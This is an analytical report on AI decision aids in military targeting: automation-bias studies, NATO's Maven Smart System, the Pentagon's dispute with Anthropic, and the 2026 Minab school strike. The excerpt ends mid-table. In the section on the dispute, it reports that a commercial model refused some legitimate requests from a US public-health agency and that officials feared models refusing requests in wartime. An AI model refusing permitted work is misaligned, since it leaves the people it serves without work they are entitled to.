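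The experiment left out several things that produced errors in earlier cases. The participants were students who looked at simple images alone for about 12 minutes, with no commander demanding more targets and no colleague shouting that an aircraft was descending. The experiment also did not test for errors of omission. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box and the label from the start, so the West Point results may understate how often such a label misleads people.

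### Soldiers who preferred their own eyes or a human source

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets played gunners operating a remote weapon. They watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. The stranger carried a gun, a camera or a phone, depending on the clip. Some clips had labels imitating those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

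Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions, but the object in the stranger's hand often did. The cadets may have relied less on the aid than Skitka's students did mainly because they could see the gun or camera on the same screen, while the students had to look elsewhere to check. The instructions' warning that labels could be wrong might also explain the result, although Skitka's students received a similar warning and still followed their computer aid. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

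*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a targeting system. The researchers found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. This gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

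This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence about over-trust, because comparing two sources shows which one people prefer, but not whether they approve bad targets from either. A soldier could approve 90 per cent of the human recommendations and 80 per cent of the software's and still trust both far too much. Giving people more information to close that gap in approval is an improvement only if the extra strikes they approve are justified.

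The study also does not disprove the account of hurried approvals in Gaza, because its participants had no commanders pressing them for more targets. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

### What senior officers say they trust

American officers also say they are wary. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of how the Army had used an AI-enabled technology in a large war, and rated how much they trusted the technology. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous.

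Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most, and trust fell to 0.47 when the number of deaths was highest. Their trust was also about a tenth of the scale higher when international rules governed the AI than when no rules did. American rules had nearly the same effect. Whether allies or adversaries had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

The officers were giving opinions about hypothetical systems and knew how many civilians had died in each case, whereas a commander relying on AI has to decide before knowing the death toll. Stated attitudes also predict behaviour poorly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI, and trust in AI did not predict the West Point errors either.

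One officer told Lushenko that for strike systems with no person to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". The sentence mixes up two measures. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it can be low even when accuracy is high, as with the launcher-finding software in the earlier example. An officer who demands 95 percent accuracy could therefore approve such software despite its low precision.

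### Why good software is harder to check

Over-trust may grow as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who rarely see mistakes get little practice in spotting them, and their checks rarely find any.

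An invented example shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. Another is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, but its reviewer has relaxed and catches 20 per cent. Over 1,000 cases, the better program is still safer, because eight errors get past its reviewer, compared with 40 for the other. But if the unit moves to unfamiliar terrain where the better program is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its reviewer still catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 80 will get through. Some of Maven's models lost far more accuracy in the Philippines than the nine percentage points in this example.

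The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. An interface that lets users accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore encourage them to accept wrong suggestions, even if its designers only wanted a record of disagreements. The report adds that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so a good first month could leave headquarters staff too trusting for the rest of a deployment.

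### Explanations persuade people of wrong answers too

A popular remedy is to have the software explain its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with AI that combined several types of input. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its conclusion from each type of input, with explanations in ordinary language. The additions raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent.

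People followed the advice more often but did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Their decisions still improved, from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent correct, because the AI was right about three times in four. For every 100 pieces of advice, the fuller version led people to follow about seven more right ones and miss about two more errors. People would do better with the plain version only if missing an error is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting good advice. The explanations might therefore be worth having when the AI suggests supply routes, but they would probably make matters worse when it suggests people to kill.

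Experience with AI protects people to some extent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled participants without AI experience in 73.3 per cent of the relevant cases, and those with it in 36.9 per cent. But bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0 per cent of the time, so a format that suits one group may not suit another.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent. When the AI added written reasoning, over-reliance rose and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. A fluent argument may therefore reduce the advantage of expertise, which is worrying for headquarters that use language models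 to summarise intelligence for specialists.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions more than a general account of its reasoning did. On a Maven screen, a note that the model was trained on few images of launchers in snow would probably help an analyst more than a paragraph on why an object resembles a launcher.

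### Confidence scores

Displaying the AI's confidence has a better record. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which explanations had failed to do. In a study of breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low confidence scores made users trust and agree with the AI less and take longer to diagnose. But the researchers also found a small drop in performance, which they attributed to over-reliance.

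A confidence score can help only if it reflects how likely the AI is to be right. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, the displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and the quality of the explanation mattered more.

### Judging before seeing the advice

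Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, an interface might prompt users for their own judgement before showing the AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

Newer evidence suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice might make people harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved problems themselves and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, a one-point rise in a person's confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 per cent, whether or not the AI was right. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much answering first reduced over-reliance.

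*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and made people more confident, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy led them to override the AI more often, but the advice still suppressed "I don't know" answers. In a headquarters, an officer who is unsure can often wait or send a drone for another look, but she may not consider either option if a label on the screen removes her doubt.

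*Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the separation further by having the person and the AI judge each case independently and using software to combine their answers, which according to the study improves accuracy. Suppose an analyst is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and the AI 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will agree on 62 and be right on 56 of those. When they disagree, the AI will be right only 63 per cent of the time. A headquarters could therefore accept the agreed answers where the stakes are low and send the other 38 cases to someone with another source of information. This works only if the analyst has not already seen the AI's answer. Six of the 62 agreed answers would still be wrong, and no disagreement would prompt anyone to check them.

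## 2025 to 2026: NATO adopts a common AI system

NATO finalised a contract for its own version of an AI system, the Maven Smart System (MSS), on 25 March 2025, only six months after identifying the formal requirement. The first user was Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* reports that the command planned to start using the system within 30 days and that NATO did not disclose the price.

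Like the American version, NATO's system puts data from many sources on one map. Officers can also use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies or social-media reports of unrest. In less than a year, NATO connected 15 other systems to it, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, which covers a speech by US Army Colonel Arnel David. David directs the programme with a team of eight. Palantir's engineers supply the platform, and military users had built about 50 applications on it by mid-2026.

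MSS can run any AI model, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an announcement on the website of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The announcement names models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add others. By November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use the system, and NATO expected to extend it to the rest of the organisation. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 member states have access. They probably have it through their officers at NATO headquarters, since several members are still deciding what their own forces should use.

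### What NATO approved

The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. NATO's communications agency, which had bought the software, confirmed that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. The alliance's Security Accreditation Board cleared the system to run on NATO's classified network for exercises, missions and other activities.

Security accreditation assesses whether a system protects the secrets on it. It does not measure how often the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, or how often staff notice the mistake. The word "accredited" may still make officers rely on the software more, as the description "extensively tested" did with the West Point cadets. NATO's announcements give no error rates and cite no independent evaluation.

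Some evidence may come from exercises. *AI in Audacious Training* (2026), by NATO's Allied Command Transformation, describes two MSS tools for the staff who run them. One drafts the events that participants must deal with, and the other proposes how the enemy would respond to their actions. NATO's training centres plan to compare these tools with the old way of working. They may measure how long staff take to write an exercise, how many versions they produce, how quickly the enemy responds, how heavy the workload is and how much material they can reuse. Experts will also judge whether the events and enemy actions are credible. These are sensible measures for people who write exercises, but none would show whether a headquarters makes better decisions with MSS.

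The tools also create a risk for the exercises. If the same system proposes the enemy's moves and helps the staff interpret them, the staff may do well by agreeing with the software, but a real enemy would have no reason to behave as the software predicts. NATO has people edit and approve the exercise events, which helps if they are willing to reject a plausible suggestion.

In November 2026 David went to Oxford Brookes University to lead what Forces News calls a first-of-its-kind AI wargaming experiment for NATO. Its 30 November article gives no results.

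### Software that helps decide what allies may see

In Afghanistan, a disclosure officer could take all night to clear a report for an ally. Palantir's unpublished documentation for MSS, which CSIS reviewed, lists a feature called machine-assisted disclosure. The feature tracks foreign disclosure rules, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. It also includes a policy library that uses a language model. The documentation covers MSS in general, and NATO's public statements about its own version do not mention the feature. Machine-assisted disclosure would matter to the alliance even if only the Americans used it, because the other members depend heavily on American intelligence.

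A Polish headquarters might need an American analyst's report on a missile unit. Software of this kind could find the disclosure rules that apply to Poland, identify a paragraph that reveals an intercepted call and draft a version that omits the paragraph. A disclosure officer could then approve the draft, or the software could send routine reports by itself.

Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version complies with two alliance standards, which cover the format of confidentiality labels and how to attach them to data. Software can apply a label exactly and almost instantly, which makes part of controlling access easy, but the label may be wrong. The database that GAO's auditors heard about was meant to serve the British and Australians but barred them, and such software would still have kept them out.

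The software can make two errors, releasing a report it should have withheld or withholding one it should have released. CSIS expects automation to speed up a notoriously slow process, but Palantir and the Pentagon do not seem to have published any measurements of its speed or its errors. In an invented example, an American headquarters produces 1,000 reports a day, of which 800 are releasable to a particular ally:

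| What the software does | Reports | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the report to the ally | 600 | 3 that it should have withheld |
| Withholds the report | 150 | 30 that it should have released |
| Refers the report to an officer | 250 | Depends on the officer |

If an officer needs ten minutes per report, the software cuts the day's work from 167 hours to 42. The ally gets most of what it needs within seconds. But three wrongful releases a day add up to more than 1,000 a year, and any one of them could expose an informant. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes the officers made when they were clearing 1,000 reports a day, presumably while tired.

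The headquarters also has to decide how likely it must be that a report is releasable before the software releases it. If R is the harm from a wrongful release and W the harm from a wrongful withholding, the software should release the report when this probability exceeds R ÷ (R + W). The threshold is 90 per cent when a wrongful release would be nine times as harmful as a wrongful withholding, and 50 per cent when the two would be equally harmful.

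In a coalition, the state that owns a secret loses its source if the software releases too much, but an ally loses a patrol if the software withholds a warning about a bomb. A state that thinks mainly of its own losses will therefore set the threshold for releasing information too high for the coalition as a whole. Allies could agree in advance on a lower threshold for warnings of immediate danger.

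Wrongful withholding is also harder to discover. An auditor can find a mistakenly released report on the ally's network, although the disclosure cannot be undone. When a report is wrongly withheld, the ally does not know that its map is missing anything, so it does not ask. If managers counted only leaks, the software could appear to improve by withholding more. Officers would have to reread a random sample of the withheld reports to estimate how many should have been released.

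### One platform for 32 states

David argues that NATO needs a common platform because it is "drowning with data" but lacks insight, and because an AI model connected to only one system has only part of the relevant information. He also argues that one platform gives the alliance better control over who may see which information. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to MSS, and NATO's innovation accelerator chose ten more European prototypes from 425 applications. In response to the worry that an American company would control European secrets, David says that NATO owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers in its own data centres.

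The isolated Patriot battery of 2003 and the years of retyping reports in Afghanistan support the case for a common platform. Such a platform also lets engineers correct a faulty algorithm once for every headquarters, instead of relying on 32 states to correct their own.

Sharing a system with the Americans is also attractive because US forces would probably do much of the fighting in a large war and are putting MSS almost everywhere. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, according to CSIS. The Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own MSS accounts from 1 October 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

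David says that generals and admirals support MSS and that the resistance comes from a "frozen middle" of officers at his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Some of them probably reject good software out of habit. Others may have seen it make mistakes, like the soldiers who switched off failing algorithms during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. NATO would need to know why these officers object before trying to persuade them.

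Owning the servers gives NATO control of its data, but the alliance still depends on Palantir to maintain the underlying software. Washington could in principle order Palantir, an American company, to stop, though there is no sign that it plans to. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* that AI models are largely interchangeable and that the real power lies with whoever controls the platform connecting them to sensors and databases. If so, running a French model on an American platform gives Europe less independence than it might seem. Every useful application that officers build on MSS also makes the system harder to leave, unless they can move the application elsewhere.

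A common platform spreads errors as efficiently as corrections. If one analyst wrongly records a building as a barracks, it may appear as a barracks at every headquarters, and a commander who telephones two allies to check will get the same wrong answer from both.

The effect on skills is slower. Delaporte points out that systems like MSS need connections, data, computing power and electricity, which an enemy will attack first. She compares them to GPS, noting that armed forces still teach soldiers to use a map and compass, and recommends that staff also train without AI. States could lose technical skill as well, because a country that stops building its own fusion software may eventually have no engineers who can examine software built elsewhere.

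### Artemis.IA and other national systems

France is keeping that skill by building Artemis.IA, a national system for processing large amounts of intelligence from many sources. Delaporte quotes Colonel Bruno de San Nicola, a technical expert in the French delegation to NATO, who sees it as a different way of working with allies. France would share finished intelligence in a form that meets common standards, but would keep control of how it was produced and would not necessarily share raw data or algorithms.

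The rest of the alliance benefits from a second opinion. If MSS and Artemis.IA process different sensor data and both identify a convoy as carrying missiles, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between two MSS screens. But finished intelligence often omits its sources, so allies could not easily check a French assessment or tell whether it drew on the same satellite image as their own. They might therefore count the same evidence twice.

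The other difficulty is that France has to pay for its own engineers, computers and training, and still has to make the results work with NATO's system. France can probably afford this, but a country as small as Estonia probably cannot. Delaporte gives no cost for Artemis.IA, and the price of NATO's system is also undisclosed, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

Other states are also looking for alternatives. In 2026 France tested an AI-powered command system called Arcadia during a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, AFCEA reports. The Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years, preferably from European companies. Switching would require a second round of training and conversion in the Netherlands. Dutch officers at NATO headquarters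 would still use MSS, perhaps with a different system at home.

De San Nicola rejects both relying completely on a common system and having countries withdraw from it. That seems right. Two or three independently built systems could be used to check each other, but 32, one for each member, would bring back the incompatible networks that led NATO to buy MSS.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

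Dependence on a supplier can be a problem even for the government with the most leverage over that supplier. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only language model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified work, including in MSS. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

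In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

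The Pentagon held that the law and the government should decide how the military uses software, and that a company should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also feared that the software could fail or refuse a request during a war. He told Fortune (2026) that realising how dependent the Pentagon was had been "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". In a court declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction.

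On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

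Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation did not meet the definition in the law. The evidence showed that once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also said that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

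On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems as a national-security risk. Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the majority considered weighing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, so the second designation appears to remain in force as of December.

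The evidence the California court reviewed gives little support to the fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, but more to the fear that the model would refuse requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, although the military used a different version. Replacing Anthropic does not remove this risk, because any supplier's model could refuse requests and any supplier could change its mind about the terms. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of the designation, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

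### Replacing Claude

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Rebuilding everything around the model took longer, because MSS used many prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and any replacement needed security approval for classified networks. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate that recertifying a system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the change, hoping for a settlement, and others went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

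The Pentagon needed less time than that. In September Michael said that all the MSS work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the whole transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried in Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was about a month after the Pentagon's deadline but only seven months after the order, and the Pentagon made the change during a war in which its forces were using Claude.

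Opinions differ about whether the replacements are better. In March, users and contractors told Reuters that Claude was superior and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often answered the same question inconsistently. In September, Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither side was neutral, since the contractors had put months of work into Claude and Michael had led the campaign to remove it. The models also changed between March and September. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how accurately the models do the military's work.

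Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, regardless of who made it, and the Pentagon now uses several. NATO's version of MSS can also switch between models. Switching protects a headquarters if one supplier withdraws, but it makes it harder for users to calibrate their trust. They learn through trial and error which of a model's answers need checking, and much of that knowledge becomes useless when the model changes. Lauren Kahn, whose experiments tested the West Point cadets, told Scientific American that she feared the risk of automation bias would be slightly higher early in the transition.

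A headquarters could reduce that risk by keeping a set of old cases with known answers and running each new model on them, so that staff learn where it fails before relying on it in an operation. The screen should also show which model wrote each summary, because an officer in another country may otherwise keep checking for the old model's mistakes.

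## 2026: The Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, as quoted in The Conway Daily Sun, called this pace "blistering" and attributed it partly to AI. The same morning, a US strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officers were using the Maven Smart System (MSS) with Anthropic's Claude, which the government had just ordered its agencies to stop using.

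### What the software did

In Iran, as in earlier exercises, Maven fused data and matched units to targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it also generated courses of action. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), based on interviews with more than a dozen people, adds that Maven suggested targets while officers were planning the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

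Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times's version is more likely, because it fits what Maven's users had said earlier about language models. US forces also hit 1,000 targets, so someone may have confused the number of targets hit with the number Claude suggested.

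An AI system that "suggests a target" may have found a launcher in new imagery or moved an old database entry to the top of a list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The naval base at Minab was a fixed site, probably on a list that US staff had compiled over decades. If Maven recommended the base, it was probably ranking an existing entry.

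Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Nobody has produced evidence that a machine made the final decision on any target in Iran. But Cooper's statement does not show how carefully officers checked targets, because it would be true whether an officer compared three recent images or only clicked "approve" on a list.

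### How the United States and Israel shared the work

The Israeli military said Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. An Israeli and an American familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence. By 11 March the Israelis had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, and Central Command had hit 5,500 targets. The two countries also worked together on the opening attack on Iran's leadership, which killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials, according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*.

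The allies pooled a good deal of intelligence but largely flew and fired separately. They have not explained how they decided which country would strike which targets. Five people told the Post that both militaries were using Maven, but the newspaper could not establish how much they used it for joint operations.

Two Israeli officials said the Americans had not discussed the Minab target with them. Israel denied any part in the strike, but it is unclear whether Israeli intelligence contributed to the target's selection. Consulting the Israelis might have prevented the strike on the school if they had their own recent information about the building. If they had taken their label for the building from the Americans, their agreement would have been no more of an independent check than the Dutch approval at Hawija.

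### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could spend longer than that on each target because they work in parallel. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would provide 28,800 person-minutes a day, or about 29 minutes per target. The figure of 20 is hypothetical, because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the Iranian targets.

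Much of the work also came before the war. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the same 20 people spent 48 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have had 58 minutes for each. If they reviewed 3,000 targets, from which commanders then chose 1,000, they would have had 19 minutes for each. Staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

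The time spent on each target may also vary widely around the average. If 100 sensitive targets, such as bunkers under a city, took three person-hours each, 10,800 of the 28,800 minutes would be left for the other 900 targets, or 12 minutes each. A single target may also contain several buildings. The Minab attack hit at least five, so 12 minutes for that target would be less than two and a half minutes per building.

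In September, Bloomberg published the most direct evidence about speed. Its sources said that work on lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts and took minutes with Maven, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No one could determine how long anyone spent on the school without the system's logs, and even a long review would have helped little if the reviewer never opened a recent image.

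A fast pace of strikes can cause harm even when each review is thorough. If reviewers let through only one wrong target in 1,000, at this campaign's pace they would expect one on the first day and five or six by 11 March. At 50 targets a day, they would expect the first after nearly three weeks and could look for its cause before the next.

### The school and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that the Iranians fenced the building off between 2013 and 2016. They took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt, and painted the walls blue and pink. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays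 quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

When news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran, the school's staff began calling parents to collect their children. Many children were still at the school when the missiles hit, and some parents had just arrived. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father who was waiting at the door told the Post he had arrived around 11:20. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

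Casualty figures depend on who was counting and on who reported the count:

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports them | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as the Washington Post reports them | At least 175 | Many |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
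| Airwars | 157 by name, at most 168 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (CNN) reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but 168 may be the total number of dead, mistaken for the number of children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count. The Airwars count is the most useful because Airwars spent months matching names to open sources. The UN mission's figures are identical to those from Airwars, so the mission may have used the Airwars list. Its figures should not count as a second confirmation without evidence that it did its own count.

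### March: an old entry in a database

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. ProPublica reports that on 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

Three days later the New York Times reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found American forces responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose code for the building still marked it as a military target. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. They had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought it unlikely.

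The Post reported the same day that the building was on an approved target list, but its sources disagreed about why. One said analysts had identified it as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area and did not know whether officers had confused the two. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months, according to Michigan Public (2026).

### July: a correct note and ignored warnings

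In early July a US official told the Associated Press that a US analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, and nobody copied the note across. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

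CNN then reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

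The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also relays CNN's report that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A general from outside Central Command had investigated, and Central Command had received the findings in April. One source said the two inquiries could not run at once. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's claims about them.

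There was a reasonable case for keeping the DIA out, since its own data were under investigation. Central Command's reported decision to restrict the interviews to a few officers is harder to defend, because other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and needed to know which check had failed. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official also attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

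### September: the UN mission and the Pentagon's own review

On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This rules out a missile aimed at the base that went astray, but is consistent with officers having believed the building was part of the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission found that US forces had acted recklessly, meaning they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead.

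The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The US government had not answered three letters from the mission, according to Shalev, so the mission presumably had to infer what American officers knew. CNN's account of ignored warnings would support the finding of recklessness if the warnings covered the school.

The UN mission said the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The other accounts do not include this detail. If so, someone had considered the site more recently than the old database entry suggests, and the failure to verify matters more than the entry's age.

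Bloomberg's investigation, published the same month, cited people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a fuller summary, although he is openly partisan and his headline overstates the finding. He lists over-reliance on AI as one failure alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm. Some staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

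On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the review until after the midterm elections, a plan that Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covers. Eight days later David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his personal view that a human had made the final decision. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the review since. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

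### Five explanations

The published accounts support five explanations, which do not exclude one another:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What the unpublished record would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database | Officials told several outlets that the entry still described a military site | Officers built the target from this entry and had nothing newer in front of them |
| Human error | Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry | A reviewer had a recent image and enough time, and approved the target anyway |
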